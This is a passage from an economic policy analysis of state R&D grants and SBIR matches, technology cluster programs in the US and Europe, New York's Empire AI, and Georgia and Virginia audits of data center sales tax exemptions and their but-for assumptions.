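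In an unpublished paper, *The (In)Effectiveness of State R&D Grants*, Maresca (2021) looked for effects on Kentucky's whole economy. Kentucky began its match in 2006 and funded it unusually well. Maresca compared the state with a "synthetic Kentucky", a weighted average of states without a match that had resembled Kentucky before 2006. Mississippi made up 68 percent of the version used for private research. By 2013 private research was 40 percent higher in the real Kentucky than in the synthetic one.

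Kentucky's gap could easily be due to chance. Maresca ran the same test on the other states as if each had started a program in 2006, and three or four of the 17 states in the test showed a bigger gap than Kentucky's. New business registrations in Kentucky were 21 percent lower than in the synthetic state in 2006, but the two had already begun to diverge in 2005. Maresca warns that the estimate for research is probably too high. Kentucky politicians boasted that the match had persuaded companies to move research into the state, and any company that moved from a comparison state would raise Kentucky's figure and lower the synthetic state's.

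### How far the research spreads

Other companies can learn from a funded project without paying for it, by reading its patents, hiring its engineers or building on its product. If enough of them do, a grant can add to national research even when the recipient gains little, and a study of recipients alone will miss most of the benefit.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured these gains for the Energy Department's SBIR awards. Comparing technologies directly would mislead, because those that receive more federal money may be more promising, so Myers and Lanahan used the state matches. If two technologies receive the same federal funding, but the companies working on one of them happen to be in states that match it, that technology gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

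Myers and Lanahan then needed to connect grants with patents. Each year the department publishes about 60 topics describing the research it wants. They compared the wording of these topics with that of earlier patents to link each topic to narrow classes of technology. A patent by any inventor in those classes could then count as a possible result, even if it never cited the recipient's work. Counting patents also avoids the problem Goolsbee identified with measuring research by spending, since higher salaries alone don't produce patents.

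For every patent that the recipients produced, others produced about three more, many of them in fields quite different from the ones the grants had targeted. Sixty percent of these additional patents were in the United States, so the country gained about 2.8 patents for each one by a recipient, including the recipient's own, and other countries gained 1.2.

The published abstract doesn't give the amount that stayed in the recipients' own states. An earlier version of the research, which the National Academies used in its review, breaks the American total down by place. That version matches patents to grants either strictly, counting only patents very close to the grant's topic, or more loosely.

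| Change in patents for each patent by recipients | Strict match | Medium match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other companies in the same cities | −0.35 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Companies elsewhere in the same states | 1.21 | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| Companies in all other states | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| Loss in other states as a share of the gain in recipients' states | 31 percent | 21 percent | 18 percent |

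Companies in other states cut back on the same technologies, perhaps because they saw less chance of beating a subsidized rival. But their losses equal only about a fifth to a third of the gains in recipients' states. In Wilson's study of research tax credits, other states' losses canceled nearly all of the gain. The last row is approximate because the rows come from separate estimates that don't add up exactly.

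The evidence covers energy companies between 2006 and 2017, and patents are a crude measure of an invention's value. Patent counts also don't show whether a grant produced a technology that would not otherwise have existed or only changed who patented it. Myers and colleagues make this criticism of most studies of the program and regard the work on spillovers as only a start on answering it. Even so, research grants look considerably more likely than location deals to produce a net gain for the country, because a company in Omaha can use an idea developed in South Carolina, whereas Omaha loses a factory that moves away.

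### Why one state may spend too little

Benefits that cross state borders strengthen the national case for a grant but weaken the case for any one state to pay for it. Suppose, for simplicity, that every patent is worth the same to the place where it appears. A state that kept all the American spillovers would gain 2.8 patents for each one by a recipient, as much as the country does. If it kept none, it would gain only the recipient's patent, or about 36 percent of the national benefit. A legislature that counted only in-state benefits would then turn down many grants worth making for the country as a whole.

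The table points towards the first case, since nearly all the positive spillovers are in recipients' states. But the average topic had recipients in about four states. If Kentucky and North Carolina both had recipients, a gain in North Carolina from a Kentucky grant would count as a gain in a recipient's state. A single state therefore probably captures less than the table suggests, though it isn't clear how much less.

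A state also has too much incentive to fund research when a grant draws that research away from its neighbors, because it counts the whole gain and ignores their loss, as in the bidding for factories. A federal grant program would account for both the losses and the benefits in other states, which is an argument for federal research funding, or for states to share the cost of research they will all use. Neither option helps a governor who needs to show voters that the benefit stayed in the state.

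The problem is probably worst for AI safety, because a better way to test a model for dangerous behavior helps every developer and regulator, and most of them are outside the state that paid for it. Matching programs do little to correct this. They follow awards a federal agency has already made, so they fund safety work only when the agency chose it.

### What a state grant buys in AI

*35 States Will Match Your SBIR Award*, a 2026 guide from Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, lists the largest group of state matches at $25,000 to $75,000 for Phase I. Illinois will add up to $75,000 to a Phase I award and up to $250,000 to a Phase II award. The smallest data center that qualifies for the state's tax exemption costs $250 million, so Illinois's largest match would cover 0.1 percent of that. The companies that train the largest models need computing on at least that scale.

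The same money lasts longer on smaller projects. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for an advanced chip, $75,000 would pay for an eight-chip server for about four months, enough to adapt an existing model to a particular industry or run a serious set of safety tests. On a training run with 10,000 chips, the $75,000 would last two and a half hours, and a $1 million loan from Michigan would last about a day and a half.

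Howell's benchmark therefore applies to AI companies that can build a prototype for a few hundred thousand dollars. These include many companies that sell AI tools but few that develop advanced models. To influence advanced model developers, a state would have to pool its money, as public compute programs do, or accept that its grant is too small to change anything. A grant might also displace less private spending when a startup is short of computing power, though well-funded AI startups resemble Wallsten's companies more than Howell's.

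Cheaper AI may weaken these programs in another way. Myers and colleagues expect AI to let a business with a few employees run far larger operations and move quickly into more profitable markets. Such a business would give up more profit by working on a government's priorities, so a grant of a given size would do less to influence what it works on.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare companies that won state AI grants with similar companies that didn't. The nearest work is a working paper by researchers at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro on federal awards, specifically AI-related SBIR Phase II awards. Chesser describes it for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows state technology programs. Three of the five states that received the most funding had a university with a top-ranked AI program. This is a correlation, and researchers who were already there may account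 for both the awards and the universities' rankings.

States could evaluate their grants better using records they already hold. Ziedonis notes that many state programs score applicants much as the federal program does, but that the scores are hard to obtain. If a state AI program kept its rejected applications and let researchers follow those companies for five or six years, it could repeat the Michigan comparison on its own grants.

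## Technology cluster programs

States fund cluster programs in the hope that researchers will get more done near others in their field than they would if they were scattered. A research grant can work without this effect. If clustering does make researchers more productive, a program could add to national research even when all its researchers moved in from other states. Otherwise, it only moves research between states or pays for work that would have happened anyway.

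### Are inventors more productive in bigger clusters?

In *California Dreamin’*, Duranton (2011) sorts the possible benefits of a cluster into sharing, matching and learning. Companies can share a specialized laboratory that none of them could afford alone. Employers and workers find a good match more easily where there are many of both, and people learn from others who work on similar problems. A company choosing a location has little reason to consider how its neighbors will benefit, so without a subsidy too few companies may cluster.

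The main evidence on research comes from Enrico Moretti's 2021 study of inventors who filed US patents between 1971 and 2007. Moretti treated each combination of a city and a research field as a cluster, and asked whether inventors file more patents when more people in their field are patenting nearby. In simplified form:

ln(patents an inventor files in a year) = 0.0676 × ln(cluster size) + controls

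The controls account for lasting differences between inventors, between companies and between cities' strengths in each field, as well as anything that affects a whole city or field in a given year. The estimate implies that an inventor files about 5 percent more patents when the cluster doubles in size and about 17 percent more when it grows tenfold.

Promising inventors may move to big clusters just as their careers take off, and a local subsidy may raise both the number of inventors and their output. To check for the first problem, Moretti followed inventors who changed cities. To check for the second, he used growth in the same companies' fields elsewhere to isolate changes in cluster size unrelated to local conditions.

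*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Wiebe 2026), a comment on Moretti's article, finds that neither of Moretti's checks worked as intended. The first did not use the change in cluster size that inventors experienced when they moved. Wiebe rebuilt it to use that change and found no effect, though the data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect. In the second, Moretti's code failed to sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's numbers from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

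The extra patents may also be worth less. Moretti reported that patents from larger clusters attracted more citations. Wiebe traced this mostly to a very small number that Moretti added to every citation count before taking logarithms. Adding it gave enormous weight to whether a patent was cited at all. Using a method that doesn't need this step, Wiebe found that doubling a cluster's size lowers citations per patent by about 5 percent, roughly as much as it raises the number of patents. This may be because companies in big clusters file more weak patents to use in lawsuits.

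Clusters may still have an effect, since the correlation remains. Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* adds that it is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones, a difference that Moretti's code had hidden. If the correlation is causal, a state building up a small cluster gets little of the benefit, and the country loses when inventors leave a large one.

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, found a clearer effect by following the most productive 5 percent of US inventors as they moved between commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market) from 1977 to 2009. Since inventors tend to move to places that are already doing well, they used only the moves that differences in state income taxes would predict. One additional top inventor moving in raised local inventors' patenting by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent among locals who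 had never worked with the newcomer or for the same employer, so companies other than the one that hired the newcomer also benefited.

The 6 percent gain is an average, and it can't apply everywhere. Inventors in the zone around San Jose filed about 4,300 patents a year, so a 6 percent gain there would be about 260 patents, too many for a single newcomer to have added. In the average zone, with about 86 patents a year, the gain would be about five, which is easier to believe.

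### Duranton's objection

Duranton accepts that clusters raise productivity, but thinks the gain is small and governments are bad at producing it. Most studies imply that doubling an industry's share of local employment is associated with about 4 percent higher productivity. Part of that gain reflects more skilled workers choosing bigger clusters. In French data, the estimated effect on wages fell from 4.3 percent to 2.1 percent once researchers accounted for workers' skills.

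Suppose a region has 10,000 AI workers who each produce $200,000 a year, and the state pays to double their number. If productivity rises by 4 percent, the original workers produce $80 million more a year. The average company deal in Slattery and Zidar's data cost $120,000 per promised job. At that price, 10,000 jobs cost $1.2 billion, and the original workers' extra output is a yearly return of about 7 percent. If only a quarter of the new jobs depended on the subsidy, the state would have to spend $4.8 billion to add 10,000 jobs that would not otherwise exist, and the return would fall below 2 percent. With the lower French estimate, both returns halve. The state would also gain the new workers' output, but if they came from a cluster in another state, their former colleagues would become a little less productive.

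It is also unclear whether governments can create a cluster where none exists. Duranton cites a survey of more than 700 clusters that found only one case of a government succeeding, in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Frederick Terman, the Stanford dean who helped build Silicon Valley, tried and failed to repeat it in New Jersey for Bell Labs. Duranton's explanation is that the newest knowledge in a field is mostly unwritten and spread among many workers, so it doesn't move easily. Clusters can also lose their advantage when technology changes, as Rochester, New York, did when digital cameras replaced film.

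Politics makes matters worse, in Duranton's view. Companies know more about their prospects than officials do, and officials know more than voters. A weak industry may find it easier to lobby for a cluster program than to improve. Few voters can judge whether a biotech program is working as easily as they can see that the garbage hasn't been collected. Duranton would rather have local governments work on transport, land use and public services. The institution that paid for the study asked to remain anonymous because it disagreed strongly with the conclusions.

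Duranton wrote when few researchers had compared subsidized clusters with unsubsidized ones. The best comparisons come from Germany and France.

### Bavaria's High-Tech Offensive

Bavaria's program is the closest of these to an American state program, because a state government designed and paid for it. From 1999 the state put about €1.45 billion into life sciences, information technology, new materials, environmental technology and mechatronics. It funded technology centers and a network linking research, business and finance across the state.

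Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2008), in *The Extension of Clusters*, used a yearly survey to follow 270 manufacturers from 1996 to 2001, including 46 Bavarian firms in the targeted industries. The chance of introducing a new product or process that required research spending rose by 7 percentage points more among the targeted firms than among the others. For new products or processes of any kind, the difference was about 5 points and could be due to chance. The money seems to have helped large firms most, though they needed it least. Firms with more than 500 employees gained about 12 points and smaller firms about 5.

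The published version, Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2010) in *Industrial innovation*, estimates the gain at 4.6 to 5.7 points, even though firms in the targeted industries cut their own research spending by 19.4 percent on average. These firms also found it easier to get outside expertise, work with public research institutes and hire research staff.

This could be crowding-out, or the cluster could be working as intended, with companies getting the same results for less money by sharing. The rise in innovation is only weak evidence for the second explanation, because the survey recorded only whether a firm had introduced something new, and a firm that halved its laboratory could still answer yes. Either way, the program did not lead companies to spend more on research.

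Some of the gain may have come from other states. Falck and colleagues included only firms that had stayed in the same state, so companies that moved to Bavaria for the money can't have inflated the result. But if Bavarian firms found staff more easily by hiring researchers from competitors elsewhere in Germany, the comparison overstates the gain, as the one between Chattanooga and Huntsville may have.

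The study can't show whether the effect lasted, because it stops in 2001, when other German states began their own programs. Innovation in the targeted industries peaked in 1999, the year the program began. That is early for new technology centers to have made a difference, which suggests that the technology boom contributed. Falck and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the program was worth its cost.

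### Germany's biotech contests

In 1995 Germany's federal research ministry launched BioRegio, a contest in which regions competed for money to build a biotechnology industry. Seventeen entered, and a jury chose Munich, the Rhineland, the Rhine-Neckar area and, by special vote, Jena. The first three received about €25 million each and Jena about €15 million, along with preferential access to the ministry's ordinary research grants. A second contest, BioProfile, drew 30 entrants and split €50 million among three winners. A state can learn from the design of these contests but not from their politics, because both were national programs.

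The regions that lost the BioRegio contest make a better comparison for the winners than the rest of the country does, because they had also wanted the money and prepared a plan. *Does the Support of Innovative Clusters Sustainably Foster R&D Activity?* (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2011) used data on all 426 German districts and accounted for differences such as the number of firms and research workers. It found that the winners pulled ahead of the losers by 72 percent in biotech patent applications and 37 percent in federally funded biotech projects.

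The result for patents depends heavily on which of the regions that lost BioRegio are in the comparison group. Engel and colleagues first left out the losers that later won BioProfile, which removed the best of them. They then added those regions back for the period before BioProfile paid out. The table shows how far BioRegio's winners ended up above or below where they would have been if they had grown like each comparison group.

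| BioRegio winners compared with | Patent applications | Federally funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| Losers that never won a contest | +61 percent | +41 percent |
| Losers that later won BioProfile | −28 percent | +52 percent |
| All losers | +15 percent | +46 percent |

The regions most like the winners did better at patenting even though they received no BioRegio money, which suggests that much of the 72 percent came from the jury's skill at picking regions that were about to grow. The figures for projects are steadier but less informative, because preferential access to federal grants was part of the prize.

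Engel and colleagues found no sign that entering the contest helped the losers, although organizers had hoped that writing a joint plan would be useful in itself. Patents grew slightly less in losing regions than in regions that had never entered. The winners may have drawn researchers away from the losers, or the losers may have been weak candidates.

The winners' lead shrank after the special funding ended. Between 2003 and 2007 they were 24 percent ahead of the losers in federally funded projects, down from 37 percent, and no longer clearly ahead of regions that had never entered. Their share of federal biotech money was 32 percent before the contest, 34 percent during it and 27 percent afterwards. Some BioRegio projects ran until 2005, so this period doesn't cleanly show what happened after the money stopped. The published version of the study, *Does Cluster Policy Trigger R&D Activity?*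 (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2013), describes the long-term results as ambiguous.

Patent data give a better picture of the later years. *Policy Influence in the Knowledge Space* (Basilico, Cantner and Graf, 2021) uses them to compare the 17 entrants before, during and after the funding. After the funding ended, biotechnology grew faster in the winning regions than in the losing ones, and inventors there combined it with other technologies more often. The difference in how often they combined technologies did not appear during the funding. Research can take that long to spread, but the same pattern would appear if the jury had chosen regions with good prospects.

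The contests had less effect on the number of companies. Engel and Heneric (2005), in *Stimuliert der BioRegio-Wettbewerb die Bildung von Biotechnologieclustern*, found that the exclusive funding did not concentrate the industry significantly more in the winning regions than in the losing ones. Dohse and Staehler (2008), in *BioRegio, BioProfile and the Rise of the German Biotech Industry*, credit the contests with speeding up German biotech's early growth, but conclude that a lasting industry needed more.

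### France's local productive systems

In the late 1990s the French government began subsidizing groups of firms in the same industry and area, which it called local productive systems. *Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2010) compares firms that benefited with firms that did not, before and after the policy started. The subsidies went to firms in industries and regions already in relative decline, and these firms' productivity kept falling behind. The paper also reports no robust effect on jobs or exports.

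Duranton puts the relative fall in productivity at about 5 percent between 1996 and 2004. The program was too small to have plausibly caused a fall that large, so the likelier explanation is that struggling firms sought the money or that officials steered it to them. The program seems to have had no effect on the firms. It may still have met a political aim if the government meant to help declining areas.

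### Eminent scholars and the American record

American states have often tried to build technology clusters around universities. Eminent-scholar programs, such as Georgia's, endow professorships to recruit well-known researchers, and other programs pay for research centers. States hope the recruits will bring grants and students, and eventually start companies.

Murata and Nakajima's results somewhat support this, since a top inventor's arrival helps even people with no connection to that inventor. But they studied people who patent heavily, and many good professors, including most who work on AI safety, rarely patent. The tax credits that drew star scientists to companies had little effect on universities, though that is weak evidence about the effect of a salary offer.

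Recruiting scholars mostly moves research within the country. Every scholar who arrives in a commuting zone in Murata and Nakajima's data left another American one, and three quarters of the moves crossed a state line. The scholar's old colleagues presumably lose some of what the new ones gain. The country gains only if the scholar does more research in the new place or helps the new colleagues more than the old ones.

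Few claims about these programs account for any of this. Wolman and Hincapie (2014) reviewed the research in *Clusters and Cluster Based Policy* and found substantial vagueness about whether cluster policies achieve their aims. Ohio's Third Frontier, which has funded technology companies and university research since 2002, is hard to evaluate. An evaluator can divide the jobs and outside investment at the companies it funded by the state's spending, but without a comparison group the result doesn't show what the spending caused, as with North Carolina's SBIR match. Counting a professor's federal grants raises the same problem, because the professor might have won them at another university.

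### Strength, competition and duration

Programs seem to do better where an industry is already strong. BioRegio's jury looked for regions that already had biotech firms and research institutes, and the winners grew. France subsidized declining industries, with no measurable effect. In Bavaria, large firms gained the most. Even Michael Porter, the business scholar who made clusters popular with governments, says a place should have the beginnings of a cluster before the government gets involved. But strong regions also tend to grow without help, as the regions that later won BioProfile did. The evidence against subsidizing weak industries is therefore firmer than the evidence that subsidies help strong ones.

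The effect of awarding funds by competition is harder to judge, because none of these studies compares a contest with another way of distributing the same money. Contests do help evaluators by leaving a record of who lost, and they require officials to write down their criteria.

The only evidence for long-term funding comes from BioRegio. If Basilico and colleagues are right, that program's benefits took about a decade to appear, which is longer than most governors stay in office. No study compares short programs with long ones.

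New York's Empire AI fits this pattern only in part. It gives researchers at Columbia, Cornell, New York University and other institutions shared use of computers at the University at Buffalo. The program builds on strong AI groups that these universities already have. But many of the researchers work in New York City, almost 300 miles from the computers, and can use them remotely. Buffalo may therefore gain a data center without the community of researchers that makes a cluster valuable.

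Governor Kathy Hochul named the founding members when she announced the project in January 2024. Because no region or group of universities competed and lost, an evaluator has no ready comparison group. Researchers whose requests for computing time are narrowly rejected could serve as one, as rejected loan applicants did in Michigan. The wait for results matters more here than in biotech because AI computers need replacing after about five years. If results took as long as BioRegio's, the state would have to pay for a second set of computers before it knew whether the first had worked.

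Empire AI adds research if its members' scientists can now run experiments they could not otherwise have paid for. It moves research if the computers help New York's universities hire professors away from other states, and it changes little if the same scientists would have found computing time elsewhere. Asking members what they would have done without the program is a weak test, because they have an interest in the answer. A better test would compare their output with that of similar departments in states without such a program, if it also counted the professors who moved.

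## State audits of data center tax breaks

Georgia has evaluated its data center exemption twice, both times through the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government. In 2022, the institute assumed that 90 percent of the state's large data centers would not be there without the exemption, a figure it borrowed from another state. In December 2025, it estimated the share from data and arrived at 30 percent. Most conclusions about the program depend on this "but-for" share. The industry grew quickly between the two evaluations, but the change in method was bigger.

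### A borrowed 90 percent

Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022) wrote the first evaluation with almost no tax records. So few companies had claimed the exemption that confidentiality rules stopped the state from publishing even the totals. The researchers instead modeled a hypothetical data center that cost $800 million to build and employed 50 people, and they used a figure from Virginia for the but-for share.

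That figure comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which economists at the University of Virginia helped prepare. They estimated that the exemption had saved companies about $400 million, or 21 percent of the cost of operating the data centers for 20 years. Bartik had published a scale that converts an incentive's share of a company's costs into the share of activity it probably causes. On that scale, 21 percent of costs implies that the exemption caused "up to 90 percent" of the activity.

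JLARC warned that the method ignored every other reason for choosing a site, but it used 90 percent, the top of the range, for all its estimates of jobs and income. Hardee and colleagues called the Virginia study highly rigorous and used the same 90 percent for Georgia.

The 21 percent is also doubtful. If $400 million is 21 percent of operating costs, those costs are about $1.9 billion over 20 years. But the data centers using the exemption had already invested more than $11 billion by 2017, so the $1.9 billion can't include most of their spending on buildings and servers. In the same study, JLARC put the exemption's cost at $33 for every $1,000 of capital investment, or about 3 percent. Bartik's scale gives smaller shares for smaller incentives, so counting the equipment as a cost would have produced a much lower figure than 90 percent.

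JLARC also found that data center jobs and investment in Virginia rose as the legislature widened the exemption. Cloud computing was growing at the same time, and JLARC called the pattern only suggestive. About 28 percent of the investment seems to have come from data centers that didn't use the exemption, so some companies were willing to build without it.

### What companies say about their own tax break

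Both evaluations that used the 90 percent figure supported it with interviews. In Virginia, data center companies ranked incentives among their top four reasons for choosing a site, and all of them said the exemption decided their choice when other costs were similar. In Georgia, industry interviewees told Hardee and colleagues that an incentive might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal". When JLARC asked companies again for its 2024 report, all of them said that letting the exemption expire would hurt Virginia's ability to attract and keep data centers.

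These companies were saving $928 million a year from the exemption by fiscal 2023. They could lose a great deal of money by saying that they would have come anyway, so they have a reason to say that the exemption matters. Consultants who advise companies on sites have a similar interest because they also sell help with negotiating incentives. JLARC acknowledged that executives' motives are impossible to verify.

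Mortenson, a contractor that builds data centers, asked owners what mattered most in choosing a site, and only 3 percent put tax credits and local incentives first. This is compatible with what companies told JLARC in answer to a different question. Electricity accounts for about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses, and companies usually consider incentives only after they have narrowed the list to a few suitable sites. An incentive could therefore decide between two finalists even if almost no company ranks it first. The interviews do not show how often two finalists are close enough for a tax break to decide between them.

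Where companies build is better evidence, though still inconclusive. JLARC points out that California and northern New Jersey are the only major US markets without an exemption or a zero sales tax, and that both are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York City. But land and power are also expensive there, which could explain the markets' small size. An exemption alone didn't attract companies to Oklahoma. Consultants found in 2019 that nobody had used the state's exemption for computer services and data processing in five years, and recommended repealing it.

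### An estimated 30 percent

By 2025, 34 data centers were using Georgia's exemption or had applied for it, so the state could release its totals. Justice and Shepherd combined these with a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states and estimated a fixed effects regression. Its simplest form looks like this:

data center activity in a state and year = the state's usual level + δ × (exemption in force) + controls

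The state's usual level accounts for lasting advantages, such as Virginia's early internet exchange point. The controls include electricity prices, the supply of workers and wages in data processing. The coefficient δ measures how much activity exceeds what these factors predict when an exemption is in force. A but-for share of 30 percent means Georgia has about 43 percent more data center activity than it would have without the exemption, since 100 is 43 percent more than 70.

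This is much better evidence than an upper limit borrowed from elsewhere, but it has weaknesses. Justice and Shepherd gave no margin of error. They measured activity by employment, which they estimated from each building's floor area using Georgia's ratio of workers to space. If the exemption leads a company to put more expensive servers in the same building, the regression will not detect that effect.

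As with research tax credits, the timing of the exemptions may not be random. Georgia created its exemption in 2018, shortly before Atlanta became one of the country's fastest-growing markets, so the regression may attribute to the exemption growth that would have happened anyway. It may also double-count projects drawn from other states, as the comparison of Chattanooga with Huntsville may have done. Both problems would make the 30 percent estimate too high.

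Justice and Shepherd suggest that the exemption may have become less important as other states copied it and Atlanta acquired a trained workforce and local suppliers. That is plausible, but comparing the new estimate with the 90 percent figure can't show a decline, because nobody measured that figure in Georgia. The new estimate is slightly above the 2 to 25 percent range that Bartik considers typical.

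### The correction and the cost of a job

In the first summary of the new evaluation, released on Christmas Eve, the state auditor credited the exemption with 28,350 jobs from construction and 5,471 from operations. In January 2026, the auditor cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that the office did not explain the error. The new figures are 30 percent of the old ones because the first summary had counted every job in the industry as a result of the exemption, including the 70 percent that Justice and Shepherd thought would have existed anyway. Their estimate of that share did not change, and their calculation of the exemption's return had already accounted for it.

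When JLARC reported in 2025 on how much Virginia spends on data center incentives, the head of the state's development agency replied that the industry supports 74,000 jobs, according to Virginia Business. That figure covers all of the industry's jobs, not just those that depend on the exemption.

The table applies both of Georgia's but-for shares to the same data for 2025. The auditor's method starts with the full $474.2 million of tax the state did not collect and subtracts the extra state tax that the new activity generates. The last two rows count only the tax that Georgia would have collected without the exemption, a correction that Justice and Shepherd discuss but don't include in their totals.

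| Georgia, 2025 | If the share is 90 percent | If the share is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs due to the exemption | 30,439 | 10,146 |
| Extra state tax from that activity | $125 million | $42 million |
| Cost per job, auditor's method | $11,500 | $42,600 |
| Tax Georgia would have collected without the exemption | $47 million | $332 million |
| Effect on the state budget | Gain of $77 million | Loss of $290 million |

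With the correction, each job costs about $28,600 at a 30 percent share. The program breaks even at about 77 percent and makes money for the state at 90 percent. These calculations leave out local taxes and assume that companies that would have come anyway would have bought just as much equipment.

Most of the jobs are also temporary. They include jobs in construction, at suppliers, and at the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their wages. Georgia's data centers directly employed about 1,870 permanent workers in 2025, and 30 percent of that is about 560. The $474.2 million of uncollected tax comes to roughly $840,000 for each of those 560 jobs, for a single year.

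The first evaluation also underestimated the cost. Hardee and colleagues projected that the exemption would cost the state $50 million in 2025, about a tenth of the later estimate. By their estimates, each job cost less than $10,000, and each dollar of lost tax added about $10.50 to the state's economy, compared with $2.86 in the 2025 evaluation.

Other published estimates also depend on an unstated but-for share. Justice and Shepherd note that Good Jobs First in effect assumes a share of zero when it adds up lost revenue. At the other extreme, a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation claimed that each dollar of incentives for data centers returned $2.10 in state and local tax. It divided all the tax data centers generated from 2017 to 2024, $5.2 billion, by a cost of about $2.5 billion, which treats every data center in Ohio as a result of the incentives. Yet a report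 for the same foundation predicted that repealing the sales tax exemption would cut investment by only about a third. With a but-for share of one third, the incentives would have both brought in and cost about $1.7 billion.

### Virginia's high rank and its losses

JLARC compares Virginia's incentives by what the state gets for each $1 million it spends or doesn't collect. Dwayne Yancey, founding editor of the nonprofit news site Cardinal News, wrote a column there on the 2025 comparison. The table sets the 2025 figures beside JLARC's 2019 estimates.

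| For each $1 million | Data center exemption, 2019 study | Data center exemption, 2025 comparison | Grants, 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 155 | 84 | 137 |
| State economic output | $26.5 million | $10.0 million | $28.7 million |
| Personal income | $14.6 million | $6.1 million | $15.1 million |
| State revenue | $720,000 | $480,000 | – |

The data center exemption ranked second only to grants in jobs, output and income. JLARC scored 75 programs and gave 19 of them the top mark for both economic benefits and revenue returned. The data center exemption was the only tax exemption among the 19. But JLARC had found in 2024 that the state got back 48 cents for each dollar of tax it gave up.

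These findings are compatible because residents receive the income, while the state pays the cost and collects only a small part of that income in tax. If $6.1 million of personal income yields $480,000 in revenue, the state collects about 8 cents per dollar of income, so the exemption would have to generate $12.7 million of income for every $1 million it costs the state to pay for itself. The exemption can rank second and still lose money if most programs do. Virginia's average incentive returned 41 cents per dollar, and its other tax exemptions returned 17.

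Yancey called the ratio of income to cost a 6.1-to-1 return on investment and doubted that abandoning it would be wise. The ratio is fair for comparing programs, but it is not a return in the ordinary sense. The models behind it count an electrician's whole wage on a data center site as a gain, though in a busy construction market that electrician might otherwise have been wiring a hospital. The ratio also depends on the but-for share. If JLARC still assumes 90 percent, using Georgia's 30 percent would cut the income to about $2 million per $1 million of cost, roughly level with the best of the other tax breaks.

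JLARC's own 2019 figures are inconsistent. It estimated that the exemption cost $52.2 million a year and generated $37.7 million in revenue, a return of 72 cents on the dollar. But if 90 percent of the activity depended on the exemption, the state would have collected only about $5 million without it, so the program was earning the state more than $30 million a year. If the share was 30 percent, the program was losing about $24 million a year. Because the result depends on this share, critics can't consistently accept the 90 percent figure and cite the 72 cents as a loss, and supporters who rely on the 90 percent figure would have to accept that a lower share could mean a loss.

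The cost per job of Virginia's tax break depends on which jobs are counted. The 2019 figure of 155 jobs per $1 million, which includes construction and supplier jobs, works out to about $6,500 per job. For jobs at the data centers, JLARC's figure was $223,125 per job, compared with $4,189 for the average Virginia incentive. The $223,125 figure seems to include every job that companies reported. Counting only jobs that would not exist without the tax break raises it to about $248,000 if they are 90 percent of the total and $744,000 if they are 30 percent.

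The benefits per dollar of tax Virginia gives up have fallen since 2019, probably in part because of what data centers buy. Computers and mechanical equipment make up 68 percent of their capital spending, and most of that goes to suppliers outside the state. Construction makes up about 20 percent, most of it spent in Virginia. As servers become more expensive, the lost tax revenue grows faster than the work residents get. Partly for this reason, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) offered legislators the option of replacing the full exemption with a partial one from 2035, when construction may have slowed.

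### Georgia's gain and the country's

Like most evaluations of incentives, these audits measure only effects within the state. Their models subtract money that leaves the state, such as payments for servers made elsewhere, but not what another state loses when a project leaves it.

Georgia's sales tax is 4 percent, so $474.2 million of lost tax implies about $11.9 billion of exempt purchases in 2025. With a but-for share of 30 percent, $8.3 billion of those purchases would have happened in Georgia anyway (the windfall), and the state gained the other $3.6 billion. Any part of that gain that would otherwise have gone to another state is relocation, and the rest is national addition. Neither Georgia nor Virginia has estimated the relocated share, d, so the table shows three possibilities.

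| Share that would have gone to another state (d) | Relocation | National addition | Georgia tax given up per dollar added nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | 27 cents |
| 90 percent | $3.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.33 |
| 100 percent | $3.6 billion | None | – |

Georgia pays about 13 cents for each dollar of purchases it attracts, whatever the value of d, so an evaluator who reports only to Georgia's legislature would see the same result in every row.

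The history of the exemptions suggests that d is high. In 2009, North Carolina and Virginia were competing for an Apple data center. When Apple seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break that would save the company an estimated $300 million over 30 years, and Apple chose North Carolina. Apple was going to build in one of the two states anyway, so the tax break could only affect which one. Virginia responded in 2010 with a broader exemption.

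Moving data centers could still help the country if it brought work to places with high unemployment, as Bartik argues. Georgia and Virginia have both set lower thresholds for tax breaks in such areas, or in counties with small populations, but with little success. Most Georgia data centers are around Atlanta. By 2019, Microsoft's site in Mecklenburg County was the only one using Virginia's exemption in a distressed area. JLARC later found that Microsoft chose the county mainly because it had a suitable site ready.

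### What the lost revenue could have paid for

Tax breaks can leave a state with less money for other public spending. Georgia's evaluators have to estimate what would have happened if the state had collected the tax and spent it in its usual proportions, with about 57 percent going to education and 23 percent to health care. Justice and Shepherd estimated that spending $474.2 million this way in 2025 would have supported 10,461 jobs. That figure is the sum of the parts in their table, which lists a slightly lower total.

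That is about 300 more jobs than the exemption created if 30 percent of the data center activity came because of it. But without the exemption, Georgia could not have collected the full $474.2 million, because 30 percent of the purchases would not have been made there. A fairer comparison is with spending the remaining $332 million.

| Georgia, 2025 | Exemption, 30 percent share | Spending $474 million | Spending $332 million |
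|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10,146 | 10,461 | 7,323 |
| Labor income | $774 million | $498 million | $349 million |
| Value added to the state economy | $1.25 billion | $625 million | $437 million |

So the exemption does better under Justice and Shepherd's assumptions, but the jobs result is sensitive to the but-for share. If that share were a little over 20 percent, the exemption and public spending would support the same number of jobs. Public spending would support more at lower shares, which include most of the range that Bartik considers typical.

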